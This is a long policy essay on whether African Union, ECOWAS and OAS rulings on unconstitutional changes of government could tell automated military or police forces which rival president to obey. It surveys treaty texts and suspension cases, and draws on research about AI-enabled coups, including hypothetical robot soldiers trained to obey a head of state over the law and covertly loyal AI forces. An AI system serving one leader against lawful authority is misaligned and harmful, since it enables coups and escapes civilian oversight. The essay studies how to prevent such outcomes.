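# Regional rules against unconstitutional changes of government as outside certifiers for automated security forces

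## Why an automated force would need to be told who won

An unconstitutional change of government is the taking or keeping of power by means that a regional organisation's rules forbid. The usual case is a military coup, but the term also covers an incumbent who loses an election and refuses to leave. The African Union, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the Organization of American States (OAS) all have such rules. They can bar an offending member state from their meetings, and they have sometimes declared which candidate won a disputed election. The drafters had human soldiers in mind. As states automate parts of their armies and police, the organisations' rulings could also be used to settle whom the machines obey.

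Two people may both claim the presidency and send orders to the same force. Guinea-Bissau came close to this in November 2025. The country voted on 23 November, and within three days both the incumbent, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, and his main rival, Fernando Dias, had declared victory without waiting for an official result, according to JURIST's *UN Secretary-General condemns Guinea-Bissau coup following national elections*. On 26 November a group of officers announced that they had taken "total control", as Amani Africa's *Emergency Session on the Situation in Guinea-Bissau* records. The army obeyed neither claimant. An automated security force, meaning military or police systems that carry out orders with few or no humans able to refuse them, would have needed a rule of obedience in advance, which is the built-in rule that fixes whose orders are valid.

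Current policy on autonomous weapons does not supply such a rule. States have affirmed that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, and United States policy requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out. Both requirements depend on knowing who heads the chain of command, which is unsettled after a disputed election. The best-known rulebook published by an AI company does not fill the gap either. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers the general-access versions and does not govern military deployments, a limit that *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticises at length.

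### Elections and force

In settled democracies armies seldom face the problem, because the defeated candidate goes home. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), explains this without leaning much on civic virtue. On the minimalist view, which he takes from Joseph Schumpeter, democracy is just a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. He begins with something cruder still, a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. Heads, the incumbent stays; tails, the incumbent leaves. The winner of each toss takes a share x of whatever there is to divide, where x is more than half, and the loser gets the rest. The loser accepts the result if

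(1 − x) + V > R

where V is the present value to the loser of carrying on with later tosses, and R is what the loser could expect from violence. A matching condition stops the winner from cancelling the next toss. When both hold, the arrangement enforces itself: each side does better by complying so long as it expects the other to comply. An incumbent can still tilt the coin or grab a bigger share, but only up to the point where the other side would rather fight.

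Peace depends heavily on how the loser rates his chances in a war. Suppose the winner takes 0.7 of each term's spoils, a fair coin decides who wins, and both sides value the next term at 80% of the present one. All future terms together are then worth 2 to either side, so a loser who complies gets 0.3 now and 2 later, or 2.3 in total. Winning a war that hands over everything for good is worth 5. At even odds, the war is worth 2.5 minus the cost of fighting, so the loser complies if that cost is above 0.2. If his odds of winning rise to 95%, the war is worth 4.75 before costs, and he complies only if the cost is above 2.45.

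Voting, unlike a coin toss, gives information about each side's chances in a war. Przeworski calls it "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong or equally armed, the side with more votes also has more fighters, so the loser can see from the count how a rebellion would probably end. Przeworski cites Condorcet, who thought in 1785 that societies adopted majority rule to put authority where the force already lay. Przeworski is not persuaded by the rival explanation, that people obey a result because they took part in producing it, and knows of no evidence for it.

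He also concedes a large exception for professional, technical warfare, where military strength no longer depends on numbers and the vote count no longer predicts who would win a fight. Votes still reveal passions and interests, so everyone can see who would mutiny and over what. The mechanism also works badly in poor countries. Przeworski puts the expected life of a democracy with an income per head under $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power) at about eight years, whereas no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Guinea-Bissau, among the world's poorest states, had already been through four coups since 1974, according to Channels TV's *AU Suspends Guinea-Bissau After Coup* (2025). Outside bodies also end up ruling on elections in the places where a losing candidate is most likely to fight.

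A professional army is the sort of technical force that Przeworski's exception describes, but it does not completely cut the link between votes and force. Soldiers come from the population that voted, and they can refuse a loser's orders, carry them out slowly, or go home. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and coups, gives the example of a military regime in Ghana in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. Discontent was so widespread in society that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

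Conscience is only part of what guides soldiers during a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest over expectations. No soldier wants to be on the losing side of a bloodbath, so each tries to guess which side the others will take, and plotters seize the radio station to influence those guesses. For soldiers who think this way, an election result is a clue to what other soldiers will do, and a foreign government's statement might be one too.

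### When machines replace the soldiers

An automated force does not guess in this way unless someone builds it to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest treatment of the consequences. The paper observes that even dictators have had to rely on other people to fight and administer for them, and that these people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. Advanced AI makes it feasible to replace them with systems that are, in the paper's phrase, "singularly loyal" to one leader.

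They do not expect this to happen by default, since military systems will attract scrutiny and there will be pressure to make them follow the law, but they worry about how that pressure might fail. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible. Davidson told AXRP that existing American law might even permit robots that simply follow the president's instructions, though he thinks this would go against the plain purpose of the Constitution.

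In Przeworski's terms, loyal machines raise R for whoever controls them. They improve the leader's odds in a fight and make fighting less of a burden, because the leader has no soldiers to persuade or lose. The vote count also loses most of its remaining value as a warning, since knowing who would mutiny is little use if those people have no part in running the force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a ruler with a wholly loyal army and police of drones and robots could put down uprisings and stay in power.

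Davidson argues that having the machines stand down whenever the presidency is in doubt can hand victory to the plotter. If 10% of a force is secretly loyal to one claimant and the other 90% defaults to inaction in a crisis, the 10% is enough to win. Human coups have succeeded with a few battalions for much the same reason. Davidson also argues more generally that no setting is neutral. At present, a constitutional crisis ends in a struggle whose outcome nobody has fixed beforehand. A government that automates its army will have built in some answer to whom the army supports, whether or not anyone thought about it.

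Forethought asks what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, but leaves the question open. Its main safeguards, such as spreading command over several officials, are meant to stop a single person from seizing control. They help less when two rival presidents each have a full set of appointees. For example, requiring three signatures from the defence ministry doesn't make an order safer if each president has a defence ministry that can supply them.

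Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised a fair objection to building in any answer, which is that a country can be too stable. He pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and that an army that always sided with legality would have stopped them. Davidson granted that a rule tied closely to present law might lock in too much. A rule that covers only who won an election would lock in less, which is one argument for keeping the rule narrow.

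These arguments are about hypothetical designs, as no automated army has yet had to choose between two presidents. The Forethought paper is about AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. AI has entered military work in an advisory role, and a coup would still need people to carry it out. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* cites accounts that United States Central Command was using Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during strikes on Iran in March 2026.

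### Asking someone outside the country

The obvious body to tell an automated force who won is the country's own electoral commission, backed by the courts. But incumbents often have a hand in appointing both, and soldiers can occupy their offices. Davidson and his co-authors add that a head of state could replace the staff of bodies like electoral commissions with loyal AI. An outside certifier is a body beyond the country's borders whose ruling on who won serves as an input to a decision inside the country. It is appealing because the incumbent does not appoint it and cannot send police to its offices.

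Three organisations are the natural candidates:

- The African Union has 55 member states and its seat in Addis Ababa. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its 15-member Peace and Security Council decides on suspensions.
- ECOWAS dates from 1975 and has its seat in Abuja. It began as an economic bloc, later adopted a protocol on democracy and good governance, and has sent troops into member states. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, left it in January 2025.
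- The OAS, founded in 1948 with its seat in Washington, takes in most of the states of the Americas. Its members adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in 2001.

The problem with these regional bodies is their membership. *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau over coup*, published by Telegraph.ng, lists participants in the Mediation and Security Council's meeting on Guinea-Bissau on 27 November 2025. They included the leaders of six West African countries, the vice president of a seventh and ministers from three more. All ten governments have their own interests, and none answers to Guinea-Bissau's voters. Forethought warns that training powerful military systems to defer completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. Courts don't have that kind of power today, because soldiers would ignore a sufficiently outrageous judgment. Forethought was discussing committees that interpret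 rules for AI, but the warning applies even more strongly to a committee of foreign governments.

The kind of ruling the outside body gives also matters. Suspension bars a member state from the organisation's meetings and organs. On 28 November 2025 the AU Peace and Security Council (2025) suspended Guinea-Bissau from all the Union's activities "until constitutional order is restored in the country". The sanction applies to the state and does not identify a rightful ruler. A machine could infer from it that the officers in charge had no valid claim, but could infer nothing about Embaló or Dias. A more informative ruling could also take a long time. Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the transitional president moved the next elections from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028, and that ECOWAS could only urge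 him to reconsider.

In recognition, a state or organisation names the person or government it treats as the lawful authority of a country. ECOWAS and the African Union recognised Adama Barrow in this way in January 2017, while Yahya Jammeh was still holding on to power in The Gambia. A government can recognise someone for good or bad reasons, and it need not explain them. Certification requires more than recognition, because a body with a mandate for the job must check the evidence and formally find that an election was valid and who won it. In December 2010, the United Nations envoy in Côte d'Ivoire, Choi Young-jin, certified that Alassane Ouattara had beaten the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo.

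Outside bodies may also decline to name a winner. During the Guinea-Bissau crisis, the chair of the African Union Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, stressed that only the national electoral commission had legal authority to proclaim the results, JURIST reported. That position is defensible in law, but an automated force required to get the winner's name from the African Union would not have received one.

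A limited search found no published proposal to make an automated force's obedience depend on recognition by foreign states or a regional body, and none of Forethought's candidate rules does so. The idea therefore has to be judged by analogous cases, most of which involve human soldiers and diplomats.

Judging such a rule means answering six questions. The first is what each organisation may declare under its own texts, since a body that can only suspend a member will never name a winner. The second is whether the African Union, ECOWAS and the OAS, under its Democratic Charter, treat like cases alike. The third is how even a consistent body could find out who won, from abroad, quickly, and perhaps against the wishes of whoever holds the ballots. The fourth is whether armed forces have ever changed sides because an outside body named a winner, or whether they were responding to something else,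 such as the approach of foreign troops. If a ruling did control an army, foreign states would have strong reason to try to control the ruling, so the fifth question is how much leverage that would give them. The last is how to write the rule so that it still works when the certifier is late, wrong or silent.

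## What each regional body has the power to declare

None of the three organisations has a rule requiring it to determine and announce who won an election. Their texts define forbidden ways of taking or keeping power, set out a procedure for suspending the state concerned, and give a council or assembly some broad authority to take other measures it thinks fit. An organisation would have to rely on that broad authority to declare that a particular candidate won. Anyone designing a force to act on such declarations needs to know what triggers each procedure, who decides, by what majority, how quickly, and what kind of decision results.

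### The African Union

The African Union still relies on a declaration made in Lomé in July 2000, in which the heads of state of its predecessor, the OAU (2000), defined unconstitutional change of government. The definition covers military coups, interventions by mercenaries and takeovers by armed dissidents or rebels, but only against a democratically elected government, so on a literal reading it excludes the overthrow of a dictator. It also covers an incumbent government's refusal to give up power to the winning party after "free, fair and regular elections".

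The Lomé leaders also set out a sequence of responses, though they did so in a declaration rather than a treaty and worded nearly every step with "should". The organisation's chairman and secretary-general condemn the change at once and warn those responsible that the organisation will not recognise it. A committee of member states then meets urgently. Those who took power get up to six months to restore constitutional order, and in the meantime their government stays out of the organisation's policy meetings. If they refuse to restore it, sanctions such as visa bans and trade restrictions follow.

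The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, commits it to the "condemnation and rejection of unconstitutional changes of governments", and Article 30 bars governments that come to power this way from the Union's activities. The *PSC Protocol*, adopted in 2002, created the Peace and Security Council to apply the rule. Under Article 7(1)(g) the Council, acting with the chairperson of the African Union Commission (the Union's secretariat), imposes sanctions whenever an unconstitutional change occurs, "as provided for in the Lome Declaration". This reference gave the declaration's 2000 definitions a legal force they had lacked. Member states also agree among themselves to accept and implement the Council's decisions, but the protocol places no direct duty on their soldiers.

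The Council can act quickly and with few votes. Each of its 15 members keeps a representative at the Union's headquarters, and no state can keep an item off the agenda. Ten members make a quorum. The Council seeks consensus first, and if that fails it decides substantive matters by two-thirds of the members voting. If all 15 vote, ten must agree. If only ten attend and vote, seven are enough, and abstentions reduce the number further. A member that is party to the situation under discussion may present its case but must then leave, so an incumbent whose country sits on the Council has no vote on that country's suspension.

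The most detailed rules are in the African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, a treaty in force since 2012 that binds only the states that have ratified it. Article 23 repeats the Lomé list but presents it as a set of examples, so other illegal means can count. The clause on incumbents, Article 23(4), now mentions a winning "party or candidate", which suits presidential elections better. The Charter also adds any change to the constitution or legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government", which can cover presidents who rewrite the rules to stay in power.

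Under Article 25(1), the Council must suspend a state once it "observes" an unconstitutional change there and diplomatic initiatives have failed. The condition about diplomacy need not cause long delays. The Council cited Article 25(1) when it suspended Guinea-Bissau two days after the coup, according to the African Union's *Communiqué of the 1315th Meeting (Emergency) of the Peace and Security Council* (2025).

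Much of Article 25 concerns the perpetrators of an unconstitutional change of government. Article 25(4) bars them from standing in the elections that restore democracy and from holding responsible posts in political institutions, though the Union has not always enforced this. A court of the Union may try them, other member states may not shelter them, and the Assembly of heads of state may also impose economic penalties. An automated force could make more use of Article 25(4) than of most of the Charter, because it disqualifies particular people. A general who led a coup cannot be the lawful president, even if he later wins a vote. But somebody must first decide who the perpetrators were, and ruling them out does not establish who the lawful president is.

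Article 23(4) presupposes that an election had a winner, but the Charter gives no organ of the Union the task of identifying the winner. It leaves elections to national institutions. States must set up independent electoral bodies and "national mechanisms" that settle disputes promptly, and a code of conduct must commit the parties to accept the result or challenge it only through legal channels. Governments must invite African Union observers, who report to the Commission's chairperson "within a reasonable time". The Charter does not state any legal effect for their findings.

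The Council took the same position on Guinea-Bissau as the Commission's chairperson and called on the officers to let the national electoral commission finish its work and let the winner take office.

A determined Council could still go further. Article 7(1)(r) of the African Union's protocol lets it decide "any other issue having implications for the maintenance of peace, security and stability", and Article 8(5) lets it set up committees of enquiry. It could appoint a committee to add up the tally sheets (the signed records of the count at each polling station) and then adopt the committee's finding by a two-thirds vote. No clause forbids this, but because none requires it, a force waiting for the Council's answer might wait indefinitely.

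Sending troops is a separate power with narrower grounds. The African Union's Constitutive Act allows the Assembly to order an intervention over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, and the text of an amending protocol adds "a serious threat to legitimate order". A member state may also request intervention to restore peace. When two people claim the presidency, both can send that request, and the Union has to determine which of them speaks for the state before it knows whether the state has invited it.

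### ECOWAS

ECOWAS can move from a political judgment to military action with as few as four votes. Its 1999 *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution* sets up a Mediation and Security Council of nine member states. The heads of state elect seven of them, and the organisation's current and previous chairs hold the other two seats. Six members make a quorum and decisions need two-thirds of those present, so four governments are enough to authorise an intervention if only six attend. The protocol has no equivalent of the African Union rule that requires a member with a stake in the matter to leave the room.

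ECOWAS can act on wide grounds, including the overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government, serious and massive violations of human rights and the rule of law, and "any other situation" its Mediation and Security Council chooses. Any member state can start the process, as can the organisation's chief official, the United Nations or the African Union. ECOWAS can respond in ways that range from sending elders to mediate to sending soldiers. In December 2025, its leaders reaffirmed that they were ready to deploy its standby force to defend constitutional order (Agbakwuru, 2025, *ECOWAS cracks down on coups, warns Jammeh, reorders regional power structure*).

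ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) sets out the bloc's democratic principles. Member states agree that leaders may come to power only through free, fair and transparent elections, and they declare "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". They also promise not to make substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before a vote unless a majority of political actors consent.

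Under Article 45, the heads of state may impose sanctions if democracy is "abruptly brought to an end by any means". These range from withholding support for the country's candidates for international posts to suspending it from all decision-making bodies. This leaves plenty of discretion, because someone has to judge what counts as abrupt, and even then the heads of state need not act. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States*, from 2012, adds financial measures such as the suspension of loans.

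The 2001 protocol leaves it to the country itself to declare the winner. Article 9 obliges the loser to concede to the candidate "finally declared the winner", following the guidelines and deadline in the law. That declaration normally comes from the electoral commission, or the court that hears appeals from it. ECOWAS's chief official may decide to send observers, who stay until the results are out and must report within fifteen days of completing their mission. Their report assesses how the election went but does not rule on who won. It can go on to the Mediation and Security Council, which may recommend measures.

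ECOWAS has come closer than the other two organisations to regulating military obedience directly. Its protocol requires the armed forces to be apolitical and "under the command of a legally constituted political authority". Articles 19 and 20 apply the same rule to the police and other security agencies, and Article 23 requires these forces to learn their country's constitution and ECOWAS principles during training. A developer could copy these provisions into the specification of an automated force almost word for word. They would work well against a general with no claim to office but would fail if two people both claimed to be president, because each would claim to be the legally constituted authority and the protocol offers no test for choosing between them.

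Article 22 is more useful in that situation. It forbids the use of arms to disperse non-violent meetings or demonstrations, regardless of who gives the order. An automated police force could follow that rule throughout a disputed succession without knowing who had won or needing a ruling from abroad. It would still need to tell a peaceful crowd from a violent one, which is hard.

A state can also withdraw from either protocol on one year's written notice, though it remains bound during that year. An incumbent who expects to lose an election in eighteen months could therefore lawfully remove the certifier before the vote.

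### The Organization of American States

The OAS first adopted a procedure in 1991, in General Assembly Resolution 1080. After any "sudden or irregular interruption" of the democratic process, or of an elected government's legitimate exercise of power, the Secretary General had to call an immediate meeting of the Permanent Council, the standing body of member states' representatives. The foreign ministers or the General Assembly then had to meet within ten days. They could adopt "any decisions deemed appropriate", according to a comparison of texts by the OAS secretariat (2001), but the resolution set no deadline for reaching a decision.

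The 1992 Washington Protocol, which took effect in 1997, added suspension to the organisation's founding treaty. Article 9 now allows the General Assembly to suspend a member "whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force". Diplomacy must have failed first, and two-thirds of member states must vote in favour. This wording does not cover an incumbent who steals an election, since he has not overthrown a government.

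The OAS's *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001) is broader. Article 19 excludes a government from the organisation's meetings if the country's democracy suffers an unconstitutional "interruption", or if an unconstitutional "alteration" of its system of government does democracy serious harm. Suspension under Article 21 still requires a special session of the General Assembly, a finding that diplomacy has failed, and the same two-thirds vote. The July 2001 draft in the secretariat's comparison kept the ten-day limit for convening ministers or the Assembly, but the final text replaced it with "immediately".

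The Charter does not define the difference between an alteration and an interruption, but Article 20, on diplomatic action, mentions only alterations, while Article 21, on suspension, mentions only interruptions. Ayala Corao and Nikken Bellshaw-Hógg (2006), in *Collective Defense of Democracy*, treat an interruption as more serious. Nikken's example of an alteration is a government breaking the independence of the judiciary. He counts the abolition of elections as an interruption, but thinks one could also happen gradually, as the electoral system erodes until the essence of democracy is gone. Both lawyers conclude that only the General Assembly can decide when an interruption has occurred. Ayala wanted an independent panel to give it an impartial assessment first, to protect democracy from hemispheric politics.

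In a January 2005 lecture, former US president Jimmy Carter offered the OAS a more concrete test, which Rudy reproduces in *A Quick Look at the Inter-American Democratic Charter of the OAS*. Carter listed eight situations that should count, including failure "to respect electoral outcomes" and arbitrary interference with judges or electoral bodies. Such a list would be far easier to build into a machine's instructions than the word "alteration". But the list was Carter's proposal, and the Charter's own terms remained undefined.

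The other obstacle is that Articles 17 and 18 depend on the consent of the government concerned. Article 17 allows a government that thinks its democracy is at risk to ask for help. Article 18 allows the Secretary General or the Permanent Council to arrange visits and other actions, but only with that government's prior agreement. Ayala describes this requirement as a veto. Article 20 avoids the veto by letting any member state or the Secretary General convene the Permanent Council over an unconstitutional alteration. The Council may then "take such decisions as it deems appropriate", and Nikken notes that its resolutions need only a majority.

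That phrase is the most likely basis for an OAS declaration that a particular person is president. The Permanent Council came close to this in 2009, when it demanded the return of Honduras's ousted president. But he was already in office when soldiers removed him, so the Council did not have to decide who had won an election.

The OAS has weak rights to gather evidence about an election. Under Articles 23 and 24, it can observe only if the member state requests it, and the government and the Secretary General must agree on the mission's scope. The observers report to the Permanent Council, and Article 25 requires them to advise it if the conditions for a free and fair election do not exist. The African Charter obliges governments to invite observers, but a government in the Americas that plans to cheat can avoid OAS observation by not requesting it.

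The Democratic Charter is also legally weaker than its name suggests, because it is a General Assembly resolution and not a treaty. Rudy, who worked in the organisation's legal department, called it soft law whose success would depend on the political will of governments. The drafters tried to strengthen it by presenting it as an interpretation of Article 9 of the founding treaty. A committee of jurists had advised them that they would not need to amend the treaty if the new text explicitly interpreted it and passed by consensus. They therefore added two paragraphs to the preamble, and every member state present approved the result. This interpretation stretches Article 9, which is about overthrow by force. Ten states, including Mexico, Haiti and Jamaica, had still not ratified the Washington Protocol in 2005, and Rudy expected legal trouble if the OAS ever tried to suspend one of them.

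### The three sets of rules compared

| | African Union | ECOWAS | OAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Coup, mercenary or rebel takeover, losing incumbent's refusal to leave, manipulation of the constitution | Abrupt end of democracy; overthrow of an elected government; any other situation the Mediation and Security Council chooses | Unconstitutional alteration (for diplomacy) or interruption (for suspension) |
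| Who decides | Peace and Security Council, 15 states | Heads of state for sanctions; Mediation and Security Council, nine states, for missions and troops | Permanent Council for diplomacy; General Assembly for suspension |
| Majority | Consensus, or two-thirds of members voting | Two-thirds of members present in the Mediation and Security Council; the 2001 protocol gives no figure for sanctions | Majority in the Permanent Council; two-thirds of all member states for suspension |
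| Time limit for deciding | None; suspension takes effect at once | None | None; suspension takes effect at once |
| Election observers | Government must invite them | ECOWAS may send them | Only at the government's request |
| Strongest measure against the state | Suspension and economic sanctions | Suspension, financial sanctions, troops | Suspension |
| Express power to name a winner | None | None | None |
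| Clause that might stretch to it | Any other issue affecting peace and stability | All matters relating to peace and security | Decisions the Permanent Council deems appropriate |

All three organisations require a two-thirds majority, but they calculate it from different totals. In the African Union, an abstention makes a decision easier to pass. In the Mediation and Security Council, an abstention counts against the decision, but an absence does not, provided enough other members attend. In the OAS General Assembly, abstentions and absences both have the same effect as no votes. Decisions are therefore hardest to pass in the OAS when many governments would rather not take a side.

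Lifting a suspension requires the same level of support as imposing one. In the OAS that is a two-thirds vote, so a little over a third of the members can keep a suspension in place after the original problem has gone. If an automated force treated suspension as a signal to ignore the government in the capital, it could go on ignoring a government that had since been properly elected.

### An annulled election

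An invented case shows how these rules would work together. Two million people vote in a presidential election. The electoral commission counts 1,040,000 votes for the challenger and 960,000 for the incumbent, a margin of four points. The incumbent petitions the constitutional court, whose judges he appointed. The court finds irregularities in several districts where the challenger is strong and annuls all 300,000 votes cast there, 210,000 for the challenger and 90,000 for the incumbent. The incumbent now leads by 870,000 to 830,000, and the court declares him re-elected with 51.2%. The challenger takes an oath of office anyway, and both send orders to an automated police force.

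If the country is in Africa, the clauses on coups, mercenaries and rebels in the African Union's charter do not apply, because nobody has used force. Article 23(4), which covers an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winner of an election, seems to fit, but the incumbent can argue that the competent court has found that he is the winner. He can add that he challenged the result through legal channels, as the Charter demands, while his opponent swore himself in.

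The incumbent can also weaken the case against himself by showing that his own election was flawed. Article 23(4) applies only after "free, fair and regular elections", so if there really was fraud in the annulled districts, the election was not regular and the clause does not apply. The clause on changing "legal instruments" helps little, because a judgment is not normally an amendment, but the Council could treat the list in Article 23 as open and add a corrupt annulment to it.

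Suppose ten of the Council's 15 members see through all this and suspend the country. The reasons they gave would determine what a machine could infer. A suspension that expressly cited Article 23(4) would imply that the incumbent had lost and, in a two-candidate race, that the challenger had won. If the suspension referred only to an unconstitutional change of government, a machine could not infer who had won, because the Council might believe, for instance, that the annulled districts should vote again. With 300,000 votes at stake in those districts and a gap of 40,000 in the rest of the country, either candidate could win a rerun.

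In West Africa the ECOWAS rules would also apply, and Article 9 of the 2001 protocol initially favours the incumbent because he is the candidate "finally declared the winner" under national law. On a literal reading, the challenger must concede. The challenger would reply that the same protocol requires independent judges and a neutral electoral body, and that a declaration from a captured court does not satisfy it. ECOWAS does not specify which provision prevails. The challenger also never held office, so no one has overthrown an elected government. The Mediation and Security Council could still take up the case as "any other situation", and four to six votes, depending on attendance, would be enough to send mediators or troops. If it sent troops to install the challenger, ECOWAS would in practice be choosing the winner under a clause that does not mention elections.

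In the Americas the incumbent might act first, by invoking Article 17 against the challenger's supporters in the street. That article allows a government to request help when its "legitimate exercise of power is at risk". His critics would need another member state or the Secretary General to invoke Article 20, and they would have to show that a court judgment amounted to an unconstitutional alteration. Carter's list would cover such a judgment, and so would Nikken's example of a judiciary that has lost its independence. A majority of the Permanent Council could then declare the challenger the winner if it deemed that appropriate. It might have no observers' report to rely on, because the incumbent did not have to request an OAS mission. Suspension would be harder still, because two-thirds of the member states would have to agree that one judgment had interrupted the democratic order, and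 a country outside the Washington Protocol could dispute their right to suspend it.

The automated police force might never receive a name in any of the three regions, and there would be no way to tell how long it should wait for one. Meanwhile, both claimants would satisfy some version of the instruction to obey the "legally constituted" authority, the incumbent because of the judgment and the challenger because of the count.

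The rules would be much easier to apply if a general arrested both men a week later. A coup is the first item in Article 23, an abrupt end to democracy under the ECOWAS protocol, and the overthrow by force that the Washington Protocol describes. Suspension could follow within days but, as in Guinea-Bissau, suspension would not settle which of the two men was president.

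## How consistently the African Union and ECOWAS apply their rules

The African Union applies its rules most consistently when soldiers openly seize power, as when a general arrests both candidates in an election. It suspends most countries where this happens, usually within about a week. It is less reliable when a coup leader later stands for election, and it seldom acts against presidents who keep power by rigging votes or rewriting the constitution. ECOWAS has similar gaps, and its penalties vary more in severity.

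Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d’état continues to surge*, a commentary for the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa, count eleven coups in nine African states from 2020 to December 2025. The African Union suspended eight of these states, all but Chad, and seven were still suspended at the time of writing. In *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, the Pretoria-based Institute for Security Studies takes a more favourable view. It finds that the Union's Peace and Security Council "consistently suspended" offending states between 2019 and 2025, though its list of coup countries omits Chad.

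The table lists the main cases since 2000 and the number of days from the takeover to the organisation's decision. Where an incumbent stayed on, the count starts from the disputed result or referendum.

| Event | Ruling | Days | How the suspension ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, February 2005: army installs the dead president's son | African Union suspension | 20 | May 2005, after the son won an election |
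| Mauritania, August 2005: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | April 2007, after a civilian won an election |
| Guinea, December 2008: coup | African Union suspension | 6 | December 2010, after a civilian won an election |
| Madagascar, March 2009: takeover with army support | African Union suspension | 3 | January 2014, after an election without the takeover's leader |
| Niger, August 2009: president extends his own term | ECOWAS suspension only | 77 | A coup removed him in February 2010 |
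| Niger, February 2010: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | March 2011, after civilian elections |
| Côte d'Ivoire, December 2010: losing incumbent stays | African Union suspension | 6 | April 2011, after his capture |
| Mali, March 2012: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | October 2012, under a civilian interim president |
| Guinea-Bissau, April 2012: coup | African Union suspension | 5 | June 2014, after elections |
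| Central African Republic, March 2013: rebel takeover | African Union suspension | 1 | April 2016, after elections |
| Egypt, July 2013: coup | African Union suspension | 2 | June 2014, after the coup leader won an election |
| Zimbabwe, November 2017: army forces the president out | None | – | – |
| Sudan, April 2019: coup | African Union suspension | 56 | September 2019, when a civilian-led cabinet took office |
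| Mali, August 2020: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | October 2020, after the junta set up a transitional government |
| Chad, April 2021: army installs the dead president's son | None | – | – |
| Mali, May 2021: coup | African Union suspension | 8 | Still in force in December 2025 |
| Guinea, September 2021: coup | African Union suspension | 5 | January 2026, after the coup leader won an election |
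| Sudan, October 2021: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | Still in force in October 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022: coup | African Union suspension | 7 | Still in force in December 2025 |
| Niger, July 2023: coup | African Union suspension | 19 | Still in force in December 2025 |
| Gabon, August 2023: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | April 2025, after the coup leader won an election |
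| Madagascar, October 2025: coup | African Union suspension | 1 | Still in force in December 2025 |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025: coup | African Union suspension | 2 | Still in force in December 2025 |
| Benin, December 2025: failed coup | ECOWAS troops | 0 | No suspension; the president stayed |

Ten of the 20 African Union suspensions in the table came within two days, and 17 came within eight. The Council's rulings are a fairly dependable signal on the narrow question of whether soldiers have just overthrown a government.

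### Zimbabwe and Chad

Zimbabwe's army took over the state broadcaster on the night of 14 November 2017, confined President Robert Mugabe to his house, and went on television to deny that this was a coup. Alpha Condé, then president of Guinea and chair of the African Union, said it looked like one. Mugabe resigned a week later, as parliament began to impeach him. Emmerson Mnangagwa, the vice-president he had sacked, became president on 24 November, and a High Court judge in Harare ruled the same day that the army had acted lawfully. The African Union welcomed Mugabe's resignation and never suspended Zimbabwe.

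The resignation gave the takeover a constitutional form, but the Council has not always accepted such resignations. *Rethinking responses to unconstitutional changes of government in West Africa* (Kanté, Koné and colleagues, 2024) describes how Malian soldiers forced President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta to resign in August 2020 after weeks of protest. The Council suspended Mali the next day. In October 2026, Sudan's foreign minister, Mohi-Eddin Salem, argued that his country's suspension no longer had a legal basis because Abdalla Hamdok, the prime minister whom the army overthrew in 2021, had later resigned in a "fully constitutional act", according to allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026). The Council had already heard his case in February and kept the suspension. A machine learning from these three cases would get conflicting answers about whether a forced resignation counts as a coup.

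The African Union treated similar successions in Togo and Chad differently. When Togo's president died in February 2005, the army installed his son Faure Gnassingbé in place of the constitutional successor. ECOWAS and then the African Union suspended Togo, and Faure stepped down within three weeks, although he won an election that April. When Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in April 2021, a military council suspended the constitution and installed his son Mahamat. The African Union's Peace and Security Council did not suspend Chad, giving it what Dersso and Shewadeg call "exceptional treatment" on the grounds that it was a front-line partner against terrorism. The Council ruled that members of the military council could not stand in the election ending the transition, but it did not enforce that decision when Mahamat Déby stood in 2024 and won.

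The African Union is charged with keeping the peace, so it had reason to consider Chad's military usefulness, but that had no bearing on whether Mahamat Déby held office lawfully. Kanté and colleagues, whose ISS report draws on interviews in four countries under military rule, think the leniency toward Chad made it hard for the Union to act decisively in later West African cases.

The Union's Commission also had a Chadian chair at the time, former prime minister Moussa Faki Mahamat. It is unclear whether that influenced the outcome. The same worry has come up at ECOWAS, whose Commission had a president from Burkina Faso during that country's 2014 uprising and one from Côte d'Ivoire during the Ivorian crisis of 2020. Sow and Li (2025) report in *Reforming ECOWAS* that these conflicts of interest hampered the organization's handling of both events.

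### Coup leaders who win elections

Article 25(4) of the African Charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections held to restore democracy, but the African Union has readmitted Egypt, Gabon and Guinea after their coup leaders won those elections.

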